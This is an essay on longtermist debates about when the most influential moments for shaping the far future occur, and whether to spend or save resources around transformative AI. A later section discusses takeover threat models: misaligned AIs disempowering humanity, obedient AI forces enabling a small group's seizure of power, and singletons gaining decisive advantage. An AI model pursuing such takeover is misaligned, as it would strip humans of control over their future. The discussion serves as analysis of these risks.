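# Later Hinges of History After Transformative AI

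## What a hinge of history is, and what it means to save influence

A hinge of history is a time when people have unusually great influence over the long-run future. Many who care about that future expect the hinge to come with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. There may also be later hinges, since after such AI exists someone will have to decide who governs a world full of AIs, what rights those AIs have and who gets the resources of space. Anyone with money, standing or expertise to devote to the far future therefore has to choose when to use it, and that choice depends a good deal on when the hinges occur.

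The people who argue about this are mostly longtermists. William MacAskill (2019), in *'Longtermism'*, defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the view that it is *the* key priority. Both views rest on the idea that civilisation could last for millions or billions of years, so nearly all the good and bad that will ever happen may still be in the future.

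### Parfit's claim

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He said that the world had never changed as fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only humans could found a civilisation that fills the galaxy, and "we could blow it".

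Parfit's books assert the claim without defending it. The talk gives one argument, that a species confined to one planet is easy to wipe out, so the time before it spreads is the most dangerous. Several prominent thinkers nonetheless seem to share the view. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited means. Its entry *Hinge of history* names Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky among those who explicitly hold that we live at the hinge, and suggests that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky implicitly hold something like it.

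Parfit's hinge lasts for centuries. Someone could save influence at the beginning of a period that long and spend it near the end, so his claim, even if true, does not establish whether to spend influence this year or save it.

### Influentialness

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) tries to make the idea precise enough to act on. It replaces "important" with "influentialness", which is how much expected good one unit of resources does if somebody spends it directly at a given time. (Expected good is the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability.) MacAskill's earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), gives a simpler test. Suppose you can give one more unit of resources to a longtermist, who must put it into direct work and may not invest it. If you would rather give it to a longtermist living in 2100 than to one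 living in 2026, you think 2100 is the more influential time.

This differs from what a historian would mean by influence, because it measures what a person could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill gives the example of someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to steer him away from politics, but didn't take it. That person was highly influential in this sense, even though they didn't change history. The measure is also of what one person can do, which may be small even in an eventful age. The twentieth century may have been more important overall than the seventeenth, but MacAskill points out that far fewer people were alive in the seventeenth, so a single altruist might have had more influence then.

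Influentialness also depends on what people at the time know. Suppose that nine thousand years ago a ferryman had time to carry only one of two families over a rising river. One family kept slaves and the other did not, and whichever crossed would found the towns from which half the world eventually took its laws. Nobody alive then could have known this, so a kind neighbour with a spare sack of grain would have had no reason to use it to persuade the ferryman rather than to feed someone hungry. MacAskill would call such a moment pivotal, but it is not influential, because nobody could have used grain to do expected good on that scale.

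The arrival of advanced AI could be like the ferry in this respect. A great deal could depend on it, but people might be so unsure what to do about it that their money would do more good if saved for better-informed people to spend later, even at a less important time.

The calculation uses the probabilities of the person deciding now. MacAskill illustrates it with simple numbers. If you have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well, your successor has an 80% chance, and good use is worth 1, then passing the unit on has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for using it yourself, so it is worth accepting a loss of up to 0.2 to pass it on. Your successor may also have different opportunities. If your best option is worth 1 and your successor has an even chance of finding one worth 2 or one worth 0.5, the successor's expected value is 1.25, and passing the unit on is better. If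 the chance of the better option is only 10%, that expected value falls to 0.65, and it is better to spend the unit yourself.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out a tension in MacAskill's account. MacAskill says we should judge influence using our own probabilities, yet he rates past people as less influential largely because of what they did not know and what they wrongly valued. Mogensen suggests imagining that the people of the time tried to do the most good according to their own beliefs, and then evaluating their choice according to ours. That seems to capture what MacAskill needs, and it fits the ferry case.

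Finally, the measure counts only direct spending. Otherwise, earlier people would nearly always count as more influential, since they could invest their money and pass on a larger sum to whoever lived at the better time. MacAskill places the measure within a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish, and a scale factor for the quality of the opportunities then available. Influentialness is this scale factor. The most influential time can therefore still not be the best time to spend, if waiting makes the sum large enough. The model separately discounts the future to account for the chance that a catastrophe or an early lock-in makes waiting pointless.

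Mogensen also objects that MacAskill's version of the hinge claim assumes humanity will survive, because it says we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Anyone who knew the claim to be true would know that extinction was not coming soon, and would have no reason to hurry to prevent it. Parfit's hinge, by contrast, is the time when preventing extinction is most urgent. The objection is weaker when the concern is what kind of civilisation survives.

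The other complaint is harder to dismiss. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, but treats lasting changes in a society's values, for instance through religious institutions, as something a person in 1600 might have achieved directly. Mogensen asks why the line should fall there. Investment can't usefully be defined as whatever one does for a distant payoff, because longtermists do nearly everything for that reason. A more useful test is whether the resource stays available for other uses, as a foundation's endowment does and money spent campaigning for a particular treaty does not. Many cases fall in between, such as training lawyers in a field of law that does not yet exist.

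### Time of perils and value lock-in

MacAskill knows of two worldviews on which the present or near future would be a hinge. He calls one the Time of Perils view, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself, engineered pathogens will soon add to the danger, and it will last until people become wise enough to handle such technologies or spread beyond one planet. This would make the present a hinge only if the danger is unusually high now and people can reduce it. If it stays high forever, there is no long future to protect, and if it will be higher later, it is better to act then.

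On the Value Lock-In view, a technology is coming that will let whoever is alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. The view's best-known proponents, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, think this technology is AI. They expect AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) to improve itself, perhaps within days or weeks, into superintelligence (AI that far exceeds even the best people). It would then either pursue its own goals with all the resources it can reach or pursue the goals of whoever controls it.

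The question of later hinges belongs to the lock-in view. It concerns a civilisation that has survived the dangers and still has most of its large decisions to make. Longtermists seem to have moved towards such concerns in recent years. The post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a personal impression that people who once worked to prevent human extinction now often worry about things like extreme concentration of power, and expresses puzzlement that so little has been published to justify the change.

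*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is really uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes having more than a trivial probability. Human extinction would be an example, as would the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if that ended any hope of coordinating them. When the feature is the values that powerful actors hold, the paper calls this global value lock-in.

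This definition allows the world to keep changing. MacAskill gives an example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines that either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence. The winner's government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect how the far future goes. Lock-in can also exist when escape is possible, because a ruler who could change course but never will has much the same effect as one who cannot.

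Nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear before a lock-in has occurred, so MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path dependence". An effect qualifies if history could easily have gone another way, if the effect can be expected to last for a good part of civilisation's whole future, and if it changes the expected value of that future. The last condition excludes lasting changes that aren't predictably better or worse. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly before it comes to rest in one slot, to answer the usual objection that history so far has been in constant flux, with almost nothing lasting. Past rulers died, and they could not fix the next generation's values or build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI might remove all of these limits.

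### Patient and urgent longtermism

Saving influence means keeping money, standing, knowledge or other means of action for later instead of using them directly now. MacAskill's 2019 post calls this "buck-passing", but does not use the term to imply shirking. *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, published in 2020 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the people most drawn to this approach. Patient longtermists think that the present does not face an unusually urgent threat or opportunity, that the crucial moment for them to act lies ahead, and that their main task is to prepare. They can prepare by saving money, building a lasting movement, researching which problems will matter most, or acquiring skills and positions that will be useful later.

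Urgent longtermists think that now is an unusually good time to have an outsized effect on the future. EA Forum's *Urgent Longtermism* distinguishes a targeted form, which depends on knowing which moments are influential, from a broad form, which is meant to improve general conditions, for example by reducing the risk of war between great powers. As 80,000 Hours observed, nearly everyone gives some weight to both the urgent and patient outlooks, and even patient longtermists would spend something on today's problems, usually AI safety and other efforts against existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a comparably drastic and permanent loss). They also have a reason to act now because a movement that never does anything is unlikely to grow.

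The labels "urgent longtermist" and "patient longtermist" combine two questions, how soon the decisive moments will come and whether to spend before they do. Most people would call someone who expects a critical decision in thirty years an urgent longtermist, yet that person may sensibly save for twenty-nine of those years. A patient longtermist may spend heavily this year on research that will be useful in a century. The combination of early hinges and good reasons to save is easy to overlook, and it matters most if the decisions after AGI soon follow its arrival.

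### The candidate moments and the positions on them

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper arguing that longtermists should care about more than existential risk, names several areas in which lock-in could follow AGI. Together with the proposal for a period of collective moral thought, they give the main candidates for later hinges:

- A constitutional settlement would fix who holds power once AGI exists, perhaps by creating a permanent world government.
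- Decisions about digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether AIs or copies of human minds) would determine how others may treat them and what legal rights they have.
- The allocation of space resources would determine who controls other planets and star systems, possibly for as long as anything lives there.
- A long reflection would be a period in which a safe civilisation, with far better tools for thinking than we have, works out what to value before it does anything irreversible.

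People can try to improve the outcome of such a moment or try to postpone it. The same paper suggests ways to postpone it, such as a temporary ban on claiming territory in space and clauses that require governments to reauthorise major treaties on digital rights. Postponement keeps the decision open. It is easily confused with saving influence, which means keeping the ability to act later. Saved influence is of little use once the decision is final.

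Four positions on later hinges follow, and they differ over both the order of events and the use of resources:

- The most influential moments are still to come, so longtermists should save much of what they have. MacAskill reached a conclusion of this kind in 2020, from the sheer number of future people and from the growth of knowledge over time.
- The AI transition, the period in which AGI and then superintelligence are developed and spread, decides who will be in a position to act at every later moment. Influence should therefore go into the transition itself.
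- Several decisive moments come in succession, each settling part of the future and leaving part of it open, so it makes sense to divide resources among them.
- The early and late moments fall within one short period, because AGI speeds up everything that comes after it. Saving then means holding resources for years or a few decades, and a fund designed to grow for centuries would miss the occasion.

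## The case that the most influential moments are still to come

The fullest argument for expecting later hinges is a chapter that MacAskill circulated in 2020 and published in 2022. It begins with a presumption in favour of saving. Civilisation may last for billions of years, so longtermists who wait two centuries lose almost none of the future they hope to improve, and their money grows while they wait. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. If that return also beat the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy would grow sevenfold. The presumption would fail if today's opportunities were so good that even a much larger sum could not do as much later. MacAskill gives two arguments that today's opportunities are probably not that good.

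### The base-rate argument

MacAskill uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption to estimate how likely it is that we live at the hinge of history, before considering any evidence about our own time. The assumption is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. If all you know about yourself is that you are one of Scotland's 5.4 million people, your chance of being among the 100 funniest of them is 100 in 5.4 million. Your chance of being among the most influential people in history is calculated the same way.

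The size of the future makes the result extreme. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even at a billion people per century there would be 10,000 trillion people to come. If humanity also settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, and each supported as many people as Earth, the total would be about a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential of them is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing a royal flush three times in a row. With only 100 trillion people to come, the chance would still be one in 100 million.

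Good evidence can overcome a very low starting probability, or prior. The usual measure of its strength is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for a time of perils or a coming lock-in rests on informal arguments about things that haven't happened yet, and few outsiders have examined those arguments closely. He doesn't see how they could justify a Bayes factor three million times that of such a trial.

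MacAskill also thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy", meaning that it is unlikely and there is a more probable explanation for why it seems true. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet nobody is suspicious of a jumbled pack. If the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, you conclude that nobody shuffled them, because that is far more probable than shuffling them into that order. Similarly, someone who seems to be living at the hinge of history may instead have reasoned badly. He suggests two biases that could be responsible. Events of our own time are more vivid to us than those of the past or future, and people who want the world to do more about extinction have a motive for thinking the danger is high.

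His example of the first bias is Li Si, a philosopher who served the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC. Li Si urged his ruler to crush the feudal lords and unify the world at once, saying, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The example is good evidence that people easily feel they are living at a uniquely important time, but it is less clear that Li Si was wrong. Although the Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years after it unified China, emperors continued to rule China, with interruptions, for some two thousand years.

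### Disputes over the prior

The calculation treats the size of the future as known, but people who fear extinction think only that its expected size is enormous. Mogensen shows that this changes the answer. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the prior for being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, not one divided by the expected value of N. Short futures contribute most to the expected value of 1/N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, each person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the top million, so the overall prior is at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's lowest figure.

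A defender of MacAskill could answer that nearly all this extra probability comes from worlds with no long future, where a longtermist seems to have little to influence. But if people in such a world could have prevented their extinction, a long future depended on what they did. Mogensen's correction therefore matters to a donor to the extent that the extinction was preventable.

Toby Ord rejected the uniform prior. Extinction or a complete lock-in can happen only once, and an early one rules out a later one, so Ord thinks the probability should fall as we look further ahead. He suggested a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of something happening on the next trial if it has not happened in n trials so far. The chance is 1/(n + 2) for someone who starts with no idea of the underlying rate, and 1/(2n + 2) for someone who thinks rates near zero or one are more likely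 than those in between. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first such event this century would be about 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. Ord would rather count lives than centuries, and since about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, that raises the chance to about 5% or 2.5%. Even someone who gave Ord's approach only a 10% weight would start with a prior of a few tenths of a per cent, and would not need a Bayes factor anywhere near 10 million.

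MacAskill replied that the result depends heavily on when you start counting, and that the rule would have led us to expect the most influential people to have lived already. Ord accepted the second point, since on the simplest version the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event was only about 1 in 2,000. MacAskill also objected that the rule gives absurd answers for other superlatives. The first person who ever lived would have had to give themselves an even chance of being the strongest person ever, despite knowing that billions would follow. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later.

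Ord estimated the chance that an event which settles the future happens in our time, while MacAskill estimated the chance that we are the people best placed to influence the future. Ord's rule seems better suited to events that can happen only once, but it doesn't show that anyone's money could change how such an event turns out, which would take evidence about the event itself.

Buck Shlegeris argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that our position is strange mainly because we are so early. If roughly a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, then living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion humans. Anyone who rejects the idea that this is the most influential century because it is too improbable should have nearly as much trouble believing that we are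 this early. They should conclude that the future will be short, or that they are living in a simulation, rather than that early people have little influence.

This also weakens the comparison with clinical trials. Suppose that a trillion trillion people will ever live, and that the million most influential are all among the first 100 billion. Learning that you are one of those 100 billion then raises your chance of being among the million by a factor of about ten trillion, from one in a million trillion to one in 100,000. So knowing today's date can have a far larger Bayes factor than any clinical trial. The calculation assumes that the most influential people live early, which is open to argument, but that assumption can be plausible without astronomically strong evidence.

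Shlegeris adds that the same reasoning counts against saving. If money can compound for centuries, then people who live early enough to invest it have far better opportunities than nearly everyone else, and the prior makes that just as suspicious. MacAskill's definition avoids a formal contradiction, since influentialness covers only direct spending. But people who doubt that they could be exceptional donors should have the same doubt about being exceptional investors.

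### The next thousand years

Donors can't send money into the past, and probably can't send it a million years ahead. MacAskill accepts that the relevant comparison is between the present and the times we can pass resources on to. He therefore considers the narrower claim that we are among the very most influential people who will live in the next 1,000 years. He thinks this is unlikely too, but it compares us with only billions or hundreds of billions of people, so its prior probability is much higher.

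The prior probability that we live at the most influential time may not be prohibitively low. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin supposes that the next 1,000 years contain one 20-year period in which longtermists should spend rather than save. The prior chance that we are in it is 1 in 50. Snodin thinks this is low enough to justify some scepticism, but high enough that longtermists should probably spend something now even without further evidence. Evidence with a Bayes factor between 5 and 6 would raise the chance to 1 in 10, and a factor of about 50 would raise it to 1 in 2, and arguments about AI could plausibly be that strong.

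MacAskill keeps considering the unrestricted claim partly because Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture of superintelligence implies it. If AI settles everything, the people who build it are the most influential who will ever live, so someone who can't believe that conclusion has a reason to doubt the picture. This is a fair argument against one dramatic view of AI, but it has much less force against the view that AI will settle a good deal and leave the rest open. It also doesn't help a donor decide whether to spend this year or in 2060, which requires some reason to expect people a few decades or centuries from now to be better or worse placed than we are.

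### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's second argument is that people's influentialness has risen over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. We should expect both to keep growing, so the people we can pass resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to improve the far future. This person would not have known about the risks from asteroids or supervolcanoes, and could have done nothing about them. They probably believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. They had no idea how long civilisation might last. They also thought slavery was part of the natural order and that women and people of other races and religions had lower moral standing, so their idea of a good future would have been very different from ours.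 MacAskill thinks it would clearly have been better for them to pass their money on to us, except perhaps where they could have shaped lasting values.

The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer. Some computer pioneers had already seen that AI might be dangerous, and a donor in 1970 knew about nuclear weapons. But that donor had not heard of nuclear winter, which scientists developed as an idea in the 1980s, and could do little about the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* came out in 1984. MacAskill doubts that anyone would reliably have prioritized reducing existential risk over other good causes without that field.

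We still have large gaps in our own knowledge. MacAskill points out that we don't know how large a disaster civilisation could survive, how to forecast more than a few years ahead, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. An answer to any of these could change which causes a longtermist funds. The argument therefore depends mainly on the growth of knowledge, since better-informed donors may do more good even if their opportunities get worse. It doesn't justify waiting forever, because MacAskill expects that growth to slow, and once it does, the harm from delay will eventually exceed the benefit.

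As a check, he also asks how much good donors could do for people of their own time. He thinks this has risen, because donors can now buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people, which they could not do in 1920. One might have expected it to fall as the world grew richer and solved its easier problems.

The comparison with 1600 is persuasive, but Mogensen doubts that it establishes a trend. MacAskill mostly compares the present with past dates and says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. At most, he has shown that we are unusually influential compared with everyone before us, which is improbable by his own base-rate argument.

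Mogensen's more practical objection is that the argument measures the wrong quantity. Someone deciding whether to save needs to compare what a unit of resources does if spent now with what it does if invested now. MacAskill instead compares what people could do by direct spending in 1600 with what they can do by direct spending today. If the value of spending and the value of investing had risen together and always been equal, the value of spending would show a clear upward trend, yet nobody at any date would have had a reason to prefer saving. The same ambiguity affects other definitions of the hinge besides MacAskill's. *Survey Article: When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?* (Roussos, Adler and colleagues, 2025) tests six definitions and proposes a seventh, judging each by how well it centres human agency, bears on decisions and has implications for resources. None fully met all three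 criteria.

Snodin suggests that apparent moral progress may be mere fashion, since societies closer to us in time tend to think more like us. If so, future people will have different values rather than better ones, and a donor who passes money on to them may fund things the donor would oppose. Someone with this view can still treat the seventeenth-century European's scientific errors as a reason to save, but not the moral errors.

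The most important objection for AI is that the trend may end. We would expect influence to rise before a peak, so we can't tell from the rise alone how far off the peak is. Shlegeris argues that the rise can't go on indefinitely, because the risk of extinction has to fall towards zero if civilisation is to last for a very long time. He agrees with MacAskill that some later year, such as the year people build the first superintelligence, is probably more influential than this one. But he thinks this may well be the decisive century, and that preparing for a particular event a few decades away is very different from building up general resources for perhaps billions of years.

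A lock-in would end the trend just as extinction would. Someone in 1600 who saved for us was relying on the future staying open for four centuries, as it did. People who save now can't assume the same if AI may soon let somebody permanently settle who holds power. MacAskill accounts for this danger in the discount rate, not in the inductive argument, so the argument could be right that later people will be more influential if they get the chance, and still be a poor guide to whether to save. A 5% chance each year that saved money becomes useless cancels a 5% annual return.

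### A single planet and unusually fast growth

MacAskill concedes that our time is special in two ways that don't depend on speculation about AI. The first is that everyone lives on one planet. A single disaster could kill everybody, a given sum is a larger share of all wealth than it would be in a civilisation spread across many star systems, and anyone can communicate with almost anyone else instantly. He says this should greatly raise the probability we give to the hinge claim.

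He then gives reasons not to change one's view too much. The chance of an asteroid collision is about one in 100 million per year, and a collision probably wouldn't kill everyone. Ord put the total existential risk this century at about one in six and attributed almost two-thirds of it to misaligned superintelligence, which a second planet would offer little protection from. Humanity may also remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even after it spreads through the solar system, messages will cross the inhabited part in hours at most, so one group could still influence the rest.

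The second concession is economic growth, which MacAskill considers the best argument for the hinge claim. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2%, in 10,000 years there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow down long before then. During rapid growth, people also work through the possible inventions faster and are more likely to reach a critical one. MacAskill says that if you think there is at least a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during such a period, you should also think there is at least a 10% chance that the present is among the most influential 10,000 years.

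However, both concessions support the view that the next few thousand years as a whole are unusually influential, while a donor needs to know whether to act now or in a later century. MacAskill adds that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable, which may remove the advantage longtermists would have in a stable world. He concludes that the next few millennia may well contain the most influential people ever, but that they have probably not been born yet.

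This conclusion relies on MacAskill's forecast that the rapid progress of the last 250 years could well slow down. He pointed to signs that growth was already slowing in the richest economies, and to demographic changes that could slow it further or even reverse it. If progress instead sped up and most of the remaining technology arrived within a few decades, fast growth would be an argument that the most influential time falls in those decades rather than in some century over the next few thousand years.

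### How MacAskill's view has changed

That is now roughly what he expects. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow, with at least a century's worth of technological development in a decade. He described his earlier scepticism as taking an "outside view", which means starting from how improbable it is to live at a special time and expecting broad trends to continue. Someone taking an "inside view" looks at the mechanisms at work and can predict that those trends will break.

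He had been informally comparing the two approaches since 2017 and had concluded that the inside view did better. People who took exponential growth seriously in early 2020 anticipated the COVID pandemic. Similar reasoning had worked for the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had become much better. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and investment was growing so fast that AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, who have exceptional prediction records, did not share many of his views.

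This is a good reason to expect rapid change, but it answers only part of the 2022 chapter. The successes he lists are predictions of how fast things would happen. The chapter also raises doubts about whether people can judge which events will matter in the long run and what they can do about them. Correctly predicting the spread of a virus or the price of solar panels is weak evidence of that ability.

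The interview contains one piece of evidence about long-run influence, and it counts against waiting. MacAskill attended seminars on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and thought the work too speculative to have much effect. He now says it has been enormously influential in how people discuss AI. Bostrom and his colleagues knew far less about AI than researchers do today, so by the inductive argument they might have done better to leave the subject to their successors. This is only one case, and someone could call such research an investment in later people's knowledge, though those people would still have been helped by early work rather than by money in a fund.

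Little of the older argument remains except its claim about moral ignorance. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that nobody yet knows enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent. In 2022 he used the same ignorance as a reason to pass money on to later people, but it is now mainly a reason to leave decisions open for them.

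He also still expects much to remain undecided. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, he estimated that the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control from humans. If he is right, about two-thirds of the variance will remain in 2100. The estimate is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. A third is an enormous share for one century out of perhaps millions, so he can no longer consider this century ordinary. But two-thirds of the variance is not the same as two-thirds of the influence, because some of what remains may depend on chance or on people whom today's savers cannot reach.

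## The case that the AI transition decides who acts at every later moment

Suppose MacAskill is right that about two-thirds of the variance in the value of the future will remain after this century. One government, a few companies, most of humanity or a population of AIs could make the decisions that settle it. People who want to spend their influence on the AI transition argue that the transition will probably determine which of these does. According to this gatekeeping argument, important decisions about constitutions, digital minds and space may come later, but whoever comes out of the transition with power will make all of them. Influencing who that is would therefore affect every later decision, while influence saved for later would be worthless if the people in power ignored its owner.

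Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose a broad regime and a narrow one are equally likely to emerge, and the broad one would get 60% of later decisions right and the narrow one 20%. A donor who moves one percentage point of probability from the narrow regime to the broad one raises the chance of a good result by 0.4 points at every later decision. A donor who waits can instead raise the broad regime's chance from 60% to 61% at one decision. That is worth half a point in expectation, because the narrow regime is equally likely to emerge and would ignore this donor. Over ten equally important decisions, the early donor does eight times as much good. But if the narrow regime would get 55% of decisions right, the two donors do equally well. The argument therefore holds only if early holders of power stay in place and different holders would decide very differently.

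### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The best-known version comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asks whether a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace summarises the reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. In past technological races, the leader has typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If AI takes many years to go from roughly human level to superintelligence, several projects will be making that transition at once, but if it takes weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else begins. Even a rival that starts before the leader finishes could still be far behind at the end, because progress speeds up along the way.

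The winner could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. He thinks an AI would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage this way. The AI's goals would then determine how all the resources within reach were used, as in the view MacAskill calls Value Lock-In.

A singleton might not need to be especially intelligent to keep control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on a chapter by Bostrom, suggests that a patient and internally united actor with no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe even with humanity's present intelligence. If so, its control would depend mainly on whether anyone is left to oppose it.

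Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave the opposing view in a guest section of Grace's post. New technologies usually spread, partly because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. AI companies now spend far more than that, and by the same arithmetic a project with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold jump. Grace added that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because copies of the same system might work for many owners.

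The gatekeeping argument can survive without a single sudden winner, since there are slower ways for power to change hands and stay there.

### Seizures of power by AIs or with their help

An AI takeover requires AIs with goals their developers did not intend, and enough ability and coordination to overpower people. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, expects that AIs that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Those AIs would make the later decisions, and a human foundation's endowment would matter only if they chose to respect it. Developers could prevent such a takeover by learning to give AIs the goals they intend. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that this is achievable with enough time and effort, but they do not predict that anyone will make the effort.

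Success in making AIs reliably do as they are told could also help a small group seize power. Rulers have always depended on other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security services. Those humans can refuse an order, overthrow the government or stand aside while someone else does. AI police and soldiers would remove this check, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. A group that controlled such systems would need hardly any supporters.

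The plan could still fail while it was under way, because the group would have to acquire its AI forces while human officers and engineers could still refuse to cooperate. Governments could also require military AIs to obey the law rather than any one leader. MacAskill expects advanced technology to let leaders prevent rebellion "unless that ability is deliberately constrained". Nobody could impose that constraint on a regime that already had the ability, which is a strong reason to spend early.

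### One country outgrowing the rest

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. When economies all grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if a country can turn its output into AI workers and robots, which then produce more output. In its simplest model, output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The formula eventually gives infinite output, which no real economy can reach, but the largest economy pulls away from the others long before then.

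The simplest version of the argument, in which the leading country outgrows the rest of the world, fails if other countries trade with each other. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the countries producing the other 75% traded among themselves, they would grow faster than the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

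The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which is the weakest part of the argument. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad. Their AIs might teach German factory workers to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that secrets would be much easier to keep once AIs did the research, because no humans would know them and be able to leak them. That might protect designs inside a data centre, but a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart to learn how it was made.

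Members of a dominant bloc might also worry that part of the bloc would later outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a strong central government could overcome this fear. It concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made a concerted effort to stop diffusion, but is unsure whether any country would. A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim most of the solar system's resources.

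*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two competing blocs and the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment and hardware. Wider deployment gives a bloc experience that improves its AI, and better AI allows wider deployment. When hardware is plentiful, a lead can grow if the product of these two effects is larger than the product of the rates at which the quality and deployment gaps would otherwise close. In one example, both effects are 0.9 and both closing rates are 0.2. The products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though AI does not speed up its own improvement.

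Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations. The blocs converged in 20–24% of them. In 39–62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the parameter values Sytsma chose to sample. About 96% of the 100-fold gaps arose in runs where AI progress fed on itself. Sytsma drew the parameter governing this feedback uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in five-eighths of all runs. The model also assumes that AIs can fully replace human workers and that their owners can control them.

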